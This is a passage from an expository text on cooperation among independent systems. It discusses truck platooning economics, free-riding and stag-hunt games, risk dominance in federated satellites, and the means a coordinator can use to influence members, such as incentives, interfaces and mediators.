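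At half the Swedish density, fewer than 30 per cent of moving trucks were in platoons when no trucks waited. An average wait of one step raised this to almost 50 per cent, but cut the share of trucks moving from 100 to about 90 per cent. Achieving the same increase without waiting would have required equipping more than twice as many trucks.

The wait looks like a bad bargain for a haulier, although Axelsson calls this a large effect for a little waiting. Axelsson cites earlier tests in which platooning saved about 5 to 10 per cent of fuel, depending on a truck's position. Even at 10 per cent, spending an extra fifth of the distance in a platoon saves only 2 per cent of a truck's fuel. Each trip also takes about 11 per cent longer, because a truck may pause for 40 seconds as often as every 6 kilometres. Waiting would save money only if the fuel for a trip cost more than five times as much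 as the driver's and truck's time.

The results were much better when drivers knew one another's plans. In this version, a driver waited only if another truck was due at the junction soon and would then take the same road. Axelsson tried different planning horizons, the longest of which allowed a wait of up to eight steps, or a little over five minutes. Even the shortest horizon clearly increased platooning compared with never waiting. The longer horizons produced almost as much platooning as waiting for as long as it took, and trucks lost far less time when few of those on the road were equipped. Information helped most at low densities, which any new scheme will have at the start.

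Axelsson concludes that platooning needs a mediator to pass the plans around. A mediator is a service created only to help members cooperate. It would have to use the mobile phone network, because the radios that link trucks in a platoon have too short a range.

The simulation measures how often platoons could form, but not whether hauliers would agree to them. It assumes that every truck reports its plans truthfully and that no haulier objects to competitors seeing its routes. The waiting rule checks only the next stretch of road, so a driver may wait for a truck that turns off at the following junction. Axelsson ran each combination of settings once on each network, so small differences between their results mean little.

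Axelsson discusses the hauliers' interests in a separate example, which is not simulated. Two trucks shuttle back and forth along a single road, starting at opposite ends. They never travel together unless one waits a step for the other, after which they can stay together. Both gain from the platoon, but only the one that waits loses time, and if both wait, they lose time for nothing. Axelsson infers that the mediator would have to become a broker that decides who waits and how to share the cost. The trucks would also need some kind of contract, since one might change its plans while the other waits at the junction.

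### How much fuel platooning saves

The benefit a haulier calculates depends heavily on what the platoon is compared with. The Dutch research organisation TNO (2021) found that reported savings of up to 16 per cent, averaged over all the trucks in a platoon, came mainly from experiments on test tracks. It cited an estimate of 6 per cent for a gap of 22 metres. In a later trial, TNO (2023) found that one automatic controller made the rear truck vary its speed so much that it used more energy than before.

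ENSEMBLE, a European project of truck manufacturers, suppliers and research institutes, compared platooning with the way trucks already drive. Seven trucks from all the EU's truck makers drove with a common system. According to the project's *Multibrand Truck Platooning* (2022), they kept a gap of about 1.5 seconds, or 33 metres at 80 kilometres an hour, and used about as much fuel as trucks do in current driving. At least 15 per cent of trucks already followed that closely without the system.

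A haulier without platooning equipment can often join an informal platoon for free by following another truck closely. This is less safe, and *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the project's report on CORDIS, the European Commission's research site, notes that such drivers often break the rules on distance. But the haulier already gets whatever fuel saving there is at that gap, so the equipment has to offer something more.

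Trials in Ohio gave higher figures. The haulier EASE Logistics ran a pair of linked trucks there and estimated a fuel saving of about 10 per cent in an early pilot, but *Rural ADS Project Update* says nobody collected official fuel data for that pilot. Fuel figures also leave out a benefit to the driver of the rear truck, who found the work less stressful.

In 2025 EASE began hauling freight with a linked pair of trucks on Interstate 70. In *Driving Change*, a presentation by the state's mobility agency and EASE, Bremer and Failla reported 8.88 miles per gallon in platoons and 7.86 otherwise, which means platooning used about 11 per cent less fuel per mile. Part of the difference may come from the roads, since the trucks platooned on the motorway and the 7.86 figure may include slower stretches.

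The total fuel saving was worth little. Roeth's *Trucking moves closer to autonomy* put it at 319 gallons, or about $1,200, over 24,422 miles, of which the trucks drove 40 per cent as a platoon. That figure is probably too high, because it is roughly a quarter of the 1,240 or so gallons the platooned miles would have taken at 7.86 miles per gallon. A saving of 11 or 12 per cent would come to about 140 gallons, worth some $540. Trucking Dive reported that each truck had a driver, with 260 hours of training. Even at $1,200, the fuel saving comes to less than $5 for each of those hours.

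### Why platooning between hauliers stalled

By late 2026 platooning between competing hauliers had apparently not moved beyond trials. One reason is that a large manufacturer had dropped it years earlier. Daimler Trucks (2019) announced that several years of tests, mostly in the United States, had shown smaller savings than expected, even in perfect conditions. When other traffic or the road split up the trucks, they lost some of the saving by accelerating to reconnect. The company saw no business case for platooning with new, aerodynamic trucks on long American routes. *Daimler Nixes Platooning, Focuses on Automation* (Park, 2019) reported that the company's head, Martin Daum, said the savings did not justify the equipment and Daimler would start no new platooning projects. Peloton Technology, an American platooning company, closed in 2021, according to SAE International's *Platooning still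 promising for trucking* (2022).

When Daimler played platooning down, it had a rival product to promote, since it was putting 500 million euros into self-driving trucks. But ENSEMBLE, whose purpose was to get platooning onto the road, came to a similar view. Its economic analysis found a direct business case for fleet owners only if the following trucks had no drivers, because the savings come from wages. With a driver in every truck, the expected benefits were mostly safer traffic and more room on the road, which go largely to other people. Platooning might therefore be worthwhile for society as a whole and still fail the participation constraint for every haulier.

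A government could make up the difference with a subsidy. Van Ark, Duijnisveld and colleagues (2017) recommended public money to speed up the introduction of platooning in *Value Case Truck Platooning*, a forecast for the route between Rotterdam and Venlo. They modelled 450 platooning trucks a day in 2020 and estimated fuel savings of 194,000 euros a year, or about 430 euros for each of those trucks. Even with safety gains included, the benefits fell 257,000 euros short of the costs. The forecast became strongly positive only near 2030, assuming that the following trucks would by then need little or no human labour.

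Van Ark and colleagues thought trucks could drive about a quarter of their kilometres in platoons. Equipment would have to work across brands, and hauliers would have to be willing to share live operational data with one another. ENSEMBLE made much progress on the technical problem of getting different brands to platoon together, but it only specified the driverless version and did not build it. European rules on following distance, driver alertness and rest times did not allow that version in 2022.

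Platooning can also harm people outside the scheme, and no haulier's calculation includes that harm. ENSEMBLE found that cars joining a motorway cut into long platoons, and it advised against long platoons near slip roads. On two-lane roads, where drivers overtake in the oncoming lane, a long convoy is a serious hazard, according to *Improving Compatibility of Truck Platooning With Existing Infrastructure* (2026). The same paper still describes the fuel savings as a promise of platooning.

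The Ohio deployment did not face the hardest part of the problem, because both trucks hauled for EASE. DriveOhio's *Ohio and Indiana Deploy Partially Automated Trucks on I-70* had announced that the two states would seek further deployments. Land Line's *More automated trucks hit I-70* (2026) reported the next one in March, which used three automated trucks from another haulier, Nussbaum Transportation. Roeth describes that project as a test of driver-assistance features such as automatic braking and lane keeping.

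In October 2026, EASE had two electric trucks without cabs carrying freight between its own sites, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Einride Driverless Electric Trucks Begin Daily Freight Operations in Ohio* (2026). The same month, Volvo trucks with Waabi's self-driving system were delivering for a customer in Texas, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Volvo, Waabi Start Commercial Autonomous Operations in Texas* (2026).

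Trucks that can drive themselves without a platoon improve the haulier's outside option, which is what it gains by not joining one. The main attraction of a driverless follower was the saved wage, and a fully self-driving truck saves the same wage without a partner, a shared route plan or a wait. Joining a platoon would then add only the fuel saving. But waiting at a junction would also cost less with no driver to pay, so the same technology could one day make platooning worthwhile for hauliers again.

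## Diagnosing why willing members still fail to cooperate

Competing hauliers mostly had too little to gain from platooning. Other arrangements fail even though every member would be better off if all took part. A member may prefer to let others contribute, fear being the only one to invest, or want a different version of the joint plan. A remedy for one of these problems may do nothing for another, or make it worse.

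### Free-riding

Suppose four members could pool their weather observations. Collecting and sharing data uses up resources worth 3 to the contributor and gives every member, including the contributor, a benefit of 2. If all four contribute, each gains 8 and uses up 3, for a net gain of 5. But a member's own contribution brings it only 2, so contributing always leaves it 1 worse off.

| Number of others who contribute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
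|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from contributing | −1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Payoff from withholding, with open access | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Payoff from withholding, with access for contributors only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With open access, all four withhold and get nothing. The routing game had the same structure, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two arrested criminals. Each gets a shorter sentence by informing on the other, but both serve less time if both keep quiet than if both inform.

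If only contributors can use the data, a member benefits from contributing as long as at least one other member does too. But a member that expects nobody else to contribute will still stay out. If it thinks each of the others will contribute with probability p, its expected gain from contributing is 6p − 1, which is positive only when p is above 1/6.

A coordinator should suspect free-riding when members keep using the shared product while their own contributions shrink or arrive late.

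The Global Earth Observation System of Systems (GEOSS) faces this problem on a large scale. It links satellites, aircraft and ground stations owned by many governments, so that users can combine data on weather, water, crops and disasters. Countries that contribute nothing also benefit. The Group on Earth Observations (GEO), which coordinates GEOSS, is a voluntary partnership of governments and international organisations formed in February 2005, according to Shibasaki and Pearlman (2009) in *Integration of Earth Observation Data*.

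GEO can hardly give access only to contributors, because open access is the purpose of the scheme. Its principles, as Ryan (2015) presented them, require full and open exchange of data, free of charge or at the cost of reproduction. A restriction would also shut out countries that have no satellites and little to contribute. GEOBENE's *International cooperation on Earth Observation in the course of GEOSS* (2007), a game-theoretic study, proposed relying on an institution such as GEO's secretariat to guide the work, set up a framework for cooperation and win political approval. Such an institution might persuade governments, but it would not change the payoffs for a government determined to free-ride.

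GEOSS has attracted many participants all the same. GIM International's *Investment Set to Continue in Open Earth Observation Data* reports that GEO includes more than 100 governments and more than 100 organisations, and describes a general shift from charging for satellite images to giving them away. Membership figures don't show how much each participant contributes. Many governments collect the data for their own use anyway, so they have already paid most of the cost. A little goodwill, or a few corrections from outside users, may be enough to justify the cost of sharing it.

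Some gaps in sharing come from legal obstacles rather than free-riding. Onsrud, Campbell and van Loenen (2010), in *Towards Voluntary Interoperable Open Access Licenses for the Global Earth Observation System*, found that users had no clear and consistent way to get lawful access to data without asking for permission. Paying governments to contribute more would not have solved this problem.

### Fear of being the only one

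Suppose two satellite operators could relay each other's data to the ground. Equipping a satellite costs an operator 5 and returns 7 only if the other operator also equips one.

| One operator's payoff | Partner equips | Partner does not equip |
|---|---|---|
| Does not equip | 0 | 0 |
| Equips | 2 | −5 |
| Equips, with a refund of 4 if left alone | 2 | −1 |

An operator cannot free-ride, because it gets nothing without the equipment. The game has two Nash equilibria, since neither operator gains by changing its decision alone when both equip or when neither does. An operator who thinks its partner will equip with probability p expects a payoff of 7p − 5 from equipping, so it equips only if p is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. Both operators may want the scheme and still stay out because each doubts that the other will equip. Hauliers face a similar "hen and egg" problem.

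Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, while either can catch a hare alone. A hunter who goes after the stag alone catches nothing.

A coordinator can promise to refund 4 to any operator that equips and finds no partner. If p is the probability that the partner also equips, the expected gain from equipping becomes 7p − 5 + 4(1 − p), or 3p − 1, so the threshold falls to 1/3. If both equip, the coordinator pays no refund. To reach the same threshold with a bigger reward, the coordinator would have to raise each operator's return from 7 to 15, paying an extra 16 in total every time the scheme succeeded. For the refund to work, operators must believe the coordinator will pay it, and the coordinator must be able to check that a claimant bought the equipment. Grogan (2018) recommended reducing the penalty for failed coordination in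 this way and designing each system to be worth something without a partner.

The refund changes which equilibrium is risk dominant. In a two-player game where both players have the same payoffs, the risk-dominant choice is the one a player would make if it thought its partner equally likely to do either thing. Grogan and Valencia-Romero (2019), in *Strategic risk dominance in collective systems design*, applied this idea, which comes from the game theorists Harsanyi and Selten, to engineering. Let L be what a member loses by joining alone instead of staying out, and G what it gains by joining a partner who has joined. The threshold is then

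u = L / (L + G)

and the measure of risk dominance is R = ln(L/G). If R is positive, staying out is risk dominant, and if it is negative, joining is. For the two operators, L is 5 and G is 2, so R is about 0.92. The refund cuts L to 1, which gives an R of about −0.69. In laboratory stag hunts, people do choose the joint option more often when the threshold is lower, though the exact relation varies between experiments.

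Members who are afraid of being alone tend to ask who else has signed, put off their orders and request guarantees.

### Federated satellites

In a federated satellite system, separately owned satellites exchange services such as relaying data. Grogan (2016) used *Orbital Federates*, a game about running space systems, and treated independent operation as the risk-dominant outcome and federation as the one with higher payoffs.

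Grogan and Valencia-Romero later compared two designs for a federation of three operators. In the relay design, operator 1 launches a satellite that relays the others' data, and it has no other source of income. In the simpler design, the satellites have no links to one another and operator 1 gets its own radar satellite. Both designs include a ground station that operator 1 opens to the others. The payoffs are net present values averaged over 1,000 simulated runs of a stylised model.

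| Design | Operator | Stays independent | All three join | Joins alone | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relay | 1 | 0 | 100 | −1,100 | 92% |
| Relay | 2 | −39 | 536 | −389 | 38% |
| Relay | 3 | 30 | 639 | −320 | 37% |
| Simpler | 1 | 0 | 271 | −104 | 28% |
| Simpler | 2 | −39 | 150 | −288 | 57% |
| Simpler | 3 | 30 | 378 | −220 | 42% |

Grogan and Valencia-Romero averaged the operators' values of R for each design, giving more weight to operators that the others depend on. The average was 0.81 for the relay design, which makes independence risk dominant, and −0.47 for the simpler design, which favours joining. If operator 2 drops out, operator 1 loses 652 in the relay design but still earns 33 in the simpler one.

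The simpler design reduces the combined payoff by more than a third, from 1,275 to 799, though Grogan and Valencia-Romero describe it as slightly less valuable. A guarantee could save the relay design, but it would have to cover 1,000 of the possible loss of 1,100 to bring operator 1's threshold down to one half.

In 1994 a White House directive told the Department of Defense and the civilian weather agency NOAA to combine their polar weather satellites in a joint programme called NPOESS. *Structured to Succeed*, by Valencia-Romero and Grogan, estimates the Department of Defense's payoff as 0.719 from a joint system, 0.680 from its own satellites, and 0.434 if it committed to the joint system and NOAA dropped out. On these figures, the Department would do better on average by joining only if the chance of NOAA staying in was above 86 per cent. NOAA had more to gain. The programme eventually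 broke up, and Valencia-Romero and Grogan suggest that this mismatch in risk may have contributed. The estimates come from a retrospective study, so they illustrate the theory but don't test it.

### Experiments with human designers

In *The strategy dynamics of collective systems*, Valencia-Romero and Grogan sort situations by two quantities. Structural fear is what a member loses by cooperating when the others don't, and structural greed is what it gains by deserting when the others cooperate. A prisoner's dilemma has both, while a stag hunt has only fear. A situation with only greed is a game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way but both suffer if neither does.

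*Structured to Succeed* tested all these situations on 40 people who had finished, or nearly finished, a degree in science or engineering. The participants worked in changing pairs on 240 tasks, 60 of each type. They sat face to face and could talk, but couldn't see each other's screens. Each pair had 105 seconds to search for good designs. Each person then had 15 seconds to choose privately between a joint and an independent strategy.

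| Situation | Both cooperated | One cooperated | Neither cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither fear nor greed | 82% | 10% | 8% |
| Stag hunt (fear) | 78% | 12% | 10% |
| Chicken (greed) | 23% | 62% | 15% |
| Prisoner's dilemma (both) | 25% | 40% | 35% |

Pairs did almost as well in the stag hunt as when there was no conflict, and greed reduced joint performance much more than fear did. But the conditions made fear easier to overcome. The participants attended the same university, could reassure each other in person, and needed to be only 50% confident that their partner would cooperate. They also received gift cards according to rank, which may have encouraged them to take advantage of their partners.

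In *Communicating the Intention*, Avsar and Grogan (2024) examined harder stag hunts, with thresholds from 55 to 85 per cent. Fourteen pairs of students, playing rival car makers, each completed 30 tasks. Before deciding, each student used a slider to report how likely collaboration was to succeed, then saw both reports and the threshold. The students' choices matched the intentions implied by their reports in 83 per cent of 840 decisions, and they collaborated in 84 per cent. In 83 cases a student switched from an independent to a joint choice, and in 80 of those the partner had signalled an intention to collaborate. When both reports pointed to collaboration, students chose not to collaborate only 19 times.

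This analysis had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how much the slider increased collaboration. *Communication increases cooperation among students in a coordination game* (Hallers-Haalboom, De Jaegher and colleagues, 2025) found that communication helped in a stag hunt. Avsar and Grogan cite earlier work in which communication did not help in a prisoner's dilemma, where a member gains by promising to cooperate and then breaking the promise.

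### Agreement on everything except the terms

Members may all want a joint plan and be ready to invest in it, but disagree about which plan to adopt. Suppose firms A and B need a common data format. A already uses X and B already uses Y, so each would have to pay to switch to the other's format.

| | B adopts X | B adopts Y |
|---|---|---|
| A adopts X | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |
| A adopts Y | 0, 0 | 2, 4 |

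Both firms would be better off with either format than with none. But A does best to insist on X whenever it thinks the chance of B giving in is above 1/3, and B reasons the same way about Y. If both hold out, neither gets anything. In practice, each member brings its own complete proposal, and nobody disputes that a common standard would be useful.

The firms need an accepted way to choose. A coin toss would give each an expected payoff of 3. They could also agree on X and have A pay B 1 towards the cost of converting, which would give each 3 for certain. Once they have settled on a format, neither gains by switching back alone, so the agreement needs little enforcement. A standards body can make the choice if members accept its decisions. GEOBENE warned that GEOSS might fail to reach good standards without guidance from an outside institution. Members can also reduce disagreement by standardising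 less, as the committee behind the MPEG video standard did.

A refund would make this conflict worse. If a coordinator paid each firm 1 whenever they failed to agree, A would lose less by holding out, so it would insist on X at any probability above 1/4.

Deciding who leads can cause the same kind of conflict. Valencia-Romero and Grogan cite a model of aircraft design in which the team responsible for weight scored 0.799 when it led and the aerodynamics team followed, 0.745 when it followed instead, and 0.738 when both tried to lead. Following was barely better than both trying to lead, so neither team had much reason to follow.

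### When members meet again

Members of a system-of-systems usually deal with one another repeatedly, which can make free-riding unprofitable. Suppose the four members with the weather data decide in every round whether to contribute, and all stop for good once anyone withholds. A member who withholds gets 6 in that round and nothing later, while a member who keeps contributing gets 5 every round. Let δ be the weight a member gives to the next round's payoff relative to the current one. Contributing is then worth 5/(1 − δ), which is at least 6 if δ is at least 1/6, so even a fairly impatient member would contribute.

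The threat works only if the others notice the withholding. If they take m rounds to notice, the member collects 6 in each round, and the threat deters it only if δᵐ is at least 1/6. With δ at 0.8, the others must notice within eight rounds. If they can never observe the withholding, as may happen with effort inside a team, the threat is useless. It also fails if everyone knows which round is the last. Nobody has a reason to contribute in that round, so a member loses nothing by withholding in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

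Larger groups have more to lose when cooperation ends, so with nine members δ would need to be only 1/16 to sustain cooperation. Martinez Martinez and Normann therefore controlled for the minimum δ when they studied repeated prisoner's dilemmas in groups of up to nine. In practice, however, one member's withholding is harder to notice in a larger group, and stopping all contributions punishes those who did contribute. People's behaviour also varies widely. Valencia-Romero and Grogan cite a review that found first-round cooperation rates from 10 to 90 per cent in repeated prisoner's dilemmas.

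In a repeated stag hunt, members base their expectations of each other on earlier rounds. A success makes the next round more likely to succeed, but an early failure can lead everyone to stay out. In *Inefficient Learning Leads to Efficient Coordination* (2026), two simulated players who didn't know the payoffs reached the better outcome if they learned slowly and made mistakes. Presumably the mistakes led them to try the joint option again, and slow learning kept them from giving up after one bad result. A coordinator might plan several trials from the start, so that one failure doesn't end the scheme.

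Members who disagree over terms can take turns if the decision comes up often, as with who leads a project. Taking turns is harder with a technical standard that will last for decades, but one firm might accept another's data format in return for getting its choice on something else.

### Telling the obstacles apart

Members' stated reasons for not cooperating are weak evidence. A free-rider may claim to be afraid of investing alone, because that claim could get it a guarantee. A reluctant member's behavior after the others have visibly committed is more informative.

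| | Free-riding | Fear of being alone | Conflict over terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The others have visibly committed | Still withholds | Joins | Joins on their terms |
| Only contributors get access | Contributing pays if others contribute | No change, since outsiders already get nothing | No change |
| Refund for failed cooperation | No help once others contribute | Lowers the threshold | Makes holding out cheaper |
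| A neutral body picks a plan | No change in the payoffs | Helps if members expect others to follow | Settles the matter |

A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs would not show whether a member is a free-rider or fearful, since both would sign. In the weather example, each of the four would expect 5 from signing and nothing from refusing. If the contract needed only three signatures and access stayed open, a free-rider who expected the other three to sign would refuse and collect 6, but a fearful member would have no reason to refuse.

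Fixing one obstacle can also expose another. Once the four members share their weather data only with contributors, nobody can free-ride, but the first to contribute still risks losing 1 if no one follows. The coordinator may need to refund that 1 to a member who contributes alone.

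## Choosing the means of influence

Payment is only one way to change a member's decision. A railway that wants more freight could pay truck firms to use its trains. It could also publish its spare capacity, help build a better terminal or connect its booking system to theirs. The best choice depends on why the firms still send freight by road.

### Anticipation, influence, reaction

*Influence strategies for systems of systems* (Shah, Sussman and colleagues, 2012) proposes the AIR (anticipation, influence and reaction) framework for choosing how to influence member systems. The coordinator works out how members would probably respond to a change, makes the change and watches what they do. Their reaction alters the situation, so the coordinator has to anticipate again.

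How a member responds to an incentive often depends on other parties. FHWA, the US highway agency, describes the choice between road and rail as one of the most complex decisions in transport, because shippers, carriers and receivers all affect it. A subsidy for carriers may achieve little if the receiving factory needs its parts within hours. *Introduction to IMs* (Smith, 2009) presents influence maps, which chart who influences whom. A coordinator could draw one before spending any money, and might find that the factory is the party to persuade.

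Shah and colleagues list five basic means of influence: incentives, information, infrastructure, integration and institutions.

### Why rail and truck carriers stop cooperating

Shah and colleagues applied AIR to a simulated freight network of trains and trucks. Cooperation between the competing carriers was fragile and sensitive to circumstances. Shah's doctoral thesis on the same framework, *Influence strategies for systems of systems* (2013), describes the carriers as self-interested and able to see only their own part of the network.

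An example with invented figures shows how those two traits can end a partnership that is still profitable. A customer pays a haulier 1,000 euros to move a container. Driving it the whole way costs 900, so the haulier earns 100. If the haulier sends the container by rail instead, it spends 200 on trucking to and from the terminals and 100 on terminal charges, and pays the railway a price p, which leaves it 700 − p. A train costs 20,000 to run and carries 40 containers, so each container costs the railway 500. Both sides gain at any price between 500 and 600, and at 550 each gains 50 per container.

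A haulier that sends eight containers on every train finds a regular return load for its trucks, which raises its profit from driving to 160 per container. Rail earns it only 150, so it stops using the train. Lowering the haulier's price from 550 to 535 per container would have kept its business and cost the railway 120 per train, whereas losing it costs the railway 4,400 per train in revenue. But the railway can't see the return load and may think a request for a lower price is a bluff.

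The train now carries 32 containers at a cost of 625 each. The other hauliers will pay at most 600 per container, so the railway can't cover its costs at any price they would accept, and they lose the service too. At 600, the railway would need at least 34 containers to break even.

Shah and colleagues conclude that a coordinator has to plan its influence carefully and keep adjusting it. Their simulation is weaker evidence about how real carriers behave. Related work often has the same weakness. Axelsson (2019) reviewed the field in *Game theory applications in systems-of-systems engineering* and found that most results had not been validated in practice.

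### The five means

All five means can change what a member gains by contributing, so all can be incentives in the broad sense. In this list, "incentives" is most useful in a narrower sense, for payments and penalties that depend on what a member does. Because the names are broad, the freight example helps to tell the five means apart.

**Incentives.** A regional government that wants to keep the train could pay the departing haulier 20 euros for every container it sends by rail. The haulier would then earn 170 euros by rail and stay. Eight containers would cost the government 160 euros per train. If the government can't tell which haulier has the return load, it may have to pay for all 40 containers, which would cost 800 euros. Most of that money would go to hauliers who were staying anyway. Payments also tend to influence behaviour only while they continue.

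**Information.** The government could instead help the haulier prove to the railway that it has a return load, which would give the railway good reason to cut its price. Information helps only if a member didn't already have it and gains by acting on it. In Axelsson's platooning model, for instance, route plans helped because drivers could stop waiting for trucks that were not coming.

Information can also send too many members the same way. Suppose a blocked main road takes 40 minutes, and a side road takes 20 minutes plus one more minute for every 50 cars that switch to it. If 1,500 drivers get the same advice and all follow it, the side road takes 50 minutes. If only 1,000 switch, both roads take 40 minutes.

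**Infrastructure.** A better terminal could cut the handling charge from 100 to 60 euros. The haulier would then earn 190 euros by rail, and nobody would have to check subsidy claims. But a terminal costing a million euros costs as much as five years of subsidies at 20 euros a container, assuming 10,000 containers a year. If the factory at the end of the line closes in the second year, the government can stop paying a subsidy, but it can't get back the cost of the terminal.

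**Integration.** The haulier's software may not be able to read the railway's bookings, so a clerk has to type in each one. SEBoK's *Architecting Approaches for Systems of Systems* notes that owners rarely see taking part as a net gain and may be reluctant to change a mature system. It suggests gateways, which translate between systems, and wrappers, which give an old system a new interface. Either can connect a member without rebuilding its equipment. The connection may fail when an owner changes its software, and it can let a fault in one system spread to another.

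**Institutions.** The carriers could agree that anyone who wants to leave must first ask for a price review and then give three months' notice. The railway would learn about the problem in time to cut its price or find other freight. An institution fails if members ignore its decisions, which is Sommerville's concern about federated bodies. It can also fail by favouring the members who founded it.

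| Means | Main cost | How fast it usually acts | What the coordinator must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentives | A payment for each action, plus checking | Weeks, if members trust the payer | What each member gains now, and whether it acted |
| Information | Collecting data and keeping it accurate | Minutes to weeks | What members don't know, and how many will react |
| Infrastructure | A large sum in advance, then upkeep | Years | Future demand |
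| Integration | Building and maintaining connections | Months | How the members' systems work |
| Institutions | Negotiation and staff time | Months to years | Whose decisions the members would accept |

The speeds are approximate, but they affect the order in which a coordinator should act. In the freight case, a new terminal would come too late to save the train, but a temporary subsidy could keep it running while the carriers negotiate a notice period.

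### Control only what must be controlled

A coordinator can waste effort on any of these means by trying to influence too much. Maier recommends "policy triage", borrowed from medicine, where doctors short of time treat the patients who would die without help before those who will recover anyway or can't be saved. Similarly, a coordinator promoting rail freight can spend money on the goods it could shift to rail, rather than on fresh fish for a morning market, which may never go by rail, or coal, which may already do so.

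The principle also applies to the joint design. According to Maier, a coordinator who tries to control too much will fail for lack of authority, but one who controls too little ends up with separate systems that don't form a whole.

Maier's example of a good choice is digital video. An encoder compresses the pictures into a stream of data, and a decoder turns the stream back into pictures. The Moving Picture Experts Group (MPEG), which wrote the standard, specified the format of the stream and the steps for decoding it, but deliberately did not specify how to compress the pictures. Any compliant decoder could therefore play any compliant stream, while firms could still compete to build encoders that gave sharper pictures from the same amount of data.

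How much a standard fixes can affect whether a firm joins it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm could earn 20 from its own closed format, while a common standard would create a market worth 100 to ten firms. If the standard fixed everything, their products would be much the same and each might earn 10, so this firm would stay out. If the standard left encoding open and this firm had a better encoder than the others, it might earn 30 and join. A firm with a poor encoder might earn only 5, but it probably couldn't sell its own format either.

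MPEG also needed broad support because the standard relied on techniques that the participating firms owned, and a firm that stayed out might not have licensed its own. Maier notes that pooling these rights can keep the cost of complying low. He thinks the balance of incentives might have been different if firms had had no room left to compete.

A coordinator can decide what to standardise by asking whether the joint result would fail if members did it differently. For example, if members read the same video stream in different ways, some viewers would get no picture, but members can produce the stream in different ways without harm as long as they all follow the format.

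### Work through the interfaces

Maier says that when members are highly independent, the interfaces are the architecture, because the central designers have nothing else to design. For example, they can't minimise the lifetime cost of the members' equipment, since the owners make the decisions that determine it. But the designers can choose connection standards that let as many owners as possible find a profitable investment.

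The Internet's designers standardised a protocol for passing data packets between networks and left the cables and applications to others. In the 1990s, this allowed groups to develop telephone calls over the Internet without help from the protocol's developers or Internet providers. However, callers had no guarantee of quality because the underlying protocols could not limit delays and errors at the same time.

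The older telephone network could guarantee service, but this required all its equipment makers to follow its protocols strictly and standards bodies to have much stronger central control. Engineers designed the Asynchronous Transfer Mode (ATM) standard to combine the telephone network's guarantees with the flexibility of a less centralized network, but Maier judged in 1998 that actual products had not achieved this. A coordinator that promises its members guaranteed service may therefore need authority it doesn't have.

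Maier also expects the greatest dangers at the interfaces. The designers of the Internet's protocols assumed good intentions, so a network that misbehaved, by accident or on purpose, could disrupt others. When Maier wrote, researchers already knew of methods that would resist deliberate misbehaviour, but network designers had not adopted them.

### Make every stage worth having

Members join at different times, and some leave. Maier advises designing for "stable intermediate forms", an idea from construction, where a half-finished building should be able to stand on its own. In a system-of-systems, each stage should do something useful, bring in enough money to keep going and have enough political support to survive. It should also make staying worthwhile for each participant.

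Suppose equipment costs a member c, is worth s to it when used alone, and is worth a further b for every other member that joins. With n members, each gains s + b(n − 1) − c. This is at least zero when

n ≥ 1 + (c − s) / b

If the equipment costs 5 (c), each member gains 2 (b) from every other member, and the equipment has no use of its own, nobody breaks even until there are four members. If the equipment is worth 3 to a member working alone, two members are enough. If it is worth 5, the first buyer needs no partner, and the coordinator doesn't have to persuade anyone that others will follow. The radar satellite in Grogan and Valencia-Romero's simpler design reduced the first operator's risk in a similar way.

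Maier expected road traffic systems to grow this way. In the United States, state and local governments would install equipment when it suited them, and drivers would buy in-car devices if they thought them worthwhile. A single national starting date was impractical. Maier also warned that a traffic system designed centrally as a whole could be worse than none if drivers didn't cooperate as planned.

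According to SEBoK, planned intermediate steps are probably not possible outside directed and acknowledged systems-of-systems, because other types have nobody in a position to carry out the plan. That seems right about schedules, but the Internet's designers had no schedule for who would join and still produced something that networks could join and leave at will. Some computers took part through occasional modem calls. A coordinator without authority can aim for the same property and check that the rest of the system would survive the departure of any one member. The freight train fails that check because it can't survive the loss of one large customer.

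### Cheap entry and the threat of exclusion

The Internet illustrates Maier's rule about building in incentives. To join, a network operator needs compatible equipment and has to follow the addressing rules. In return, the operator gets access to the large backbone networks, and through them to everyone else. Because joining requires so little and the benefits are so large, most operators need no further persuasion.

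Maier reports that the Internet Engineering Task Force avoided putting much effort into standards that would spread only if a central authority paid for or imposed them. It preferred to adopt methods already in wide use. In new areas, it tried to act early so that following the standard would be the cheapest option.

The main sanction is for the large providers to refuse a network's traffic. Maier observed that there were few backbone providers and that nearly all bought equipment from a very small set of manufacturers. A small group could therefore set the rules in practice, and others followed to keep their access.

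Exclusion works best when it harms the excluded network far more than the networks that cut it off. A large provider loses little by dropping a small network that sends harmful traffic, while the small network may lose most of its connections. The threat is much less believable between two large providers, because the customers of both would complain. Exclusion is also too severe for minor offences. A network that announces more address blocks than it needs puts a small burden on other networks, and few providers would cut off its users over that.

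Members can't be punished by exclusion when the joint result has to stay open to everyone, as with GEOSS's earth observation data. Elsewhere, exclusion works only if members notice who has broken the rules. It also hurts everyone if the arrangement needs the offender's contribution. For example, if the railway banned the haulier that left, the train would still be eight containers short.

### Mediators

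Carriers that can't see each other's costs or plans may need a mediator. Axelsson, in *Systems-of-Systems Design Patterns*, reviewed 17 papers and collected 38 reusable designs for systems-of-systems. Many of them were mediators, which the review sorts by what they do:

- A communication mediator passes messages on, as a router does.
- A conversion mediator changes data into a form that another member can use, as a translator does.
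- A control mediator watches what is happening, plans a response or sets it in motion.

Axelsson adds that control over independent members amounts to one party telling another what it would like done, and that the balance of power between them determines how likely the other is to comply. A platooning service can ask a truck to wait at a junction, but the driver may go on. The driver is more likely to wait if the service holds the other truck's payment and releases it only after the wait.

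Somebody has to pay for a mediator, because it has no business outside the arrangement. Suppose a platooning service costs 50,000 euros a year and each platoon produces a joint gain of 14 euros. With 10,000 platoons a year, the service costs 5 euros per platoon and leaves 9 for the hauliers. With 2,000, it costs 25 euros per platoon, which is more than the joint gain. A coordinator might have to cover the loss until there are about 3,600 platoons a year, and it should decide beforehand how long it will do so.

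Members also need to trust the mediator with what they tell it. Hauliers would hesitate to send their routes to a service owned by a competitor. A neutral broker could compare the hauliers' alternatives with the railway's costs and propose a price without revealing either. The hauliers would then have a reason to exaggerate how good their alternatives are, so the payments would have to be designed to deal with this.

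### Tying members' results together

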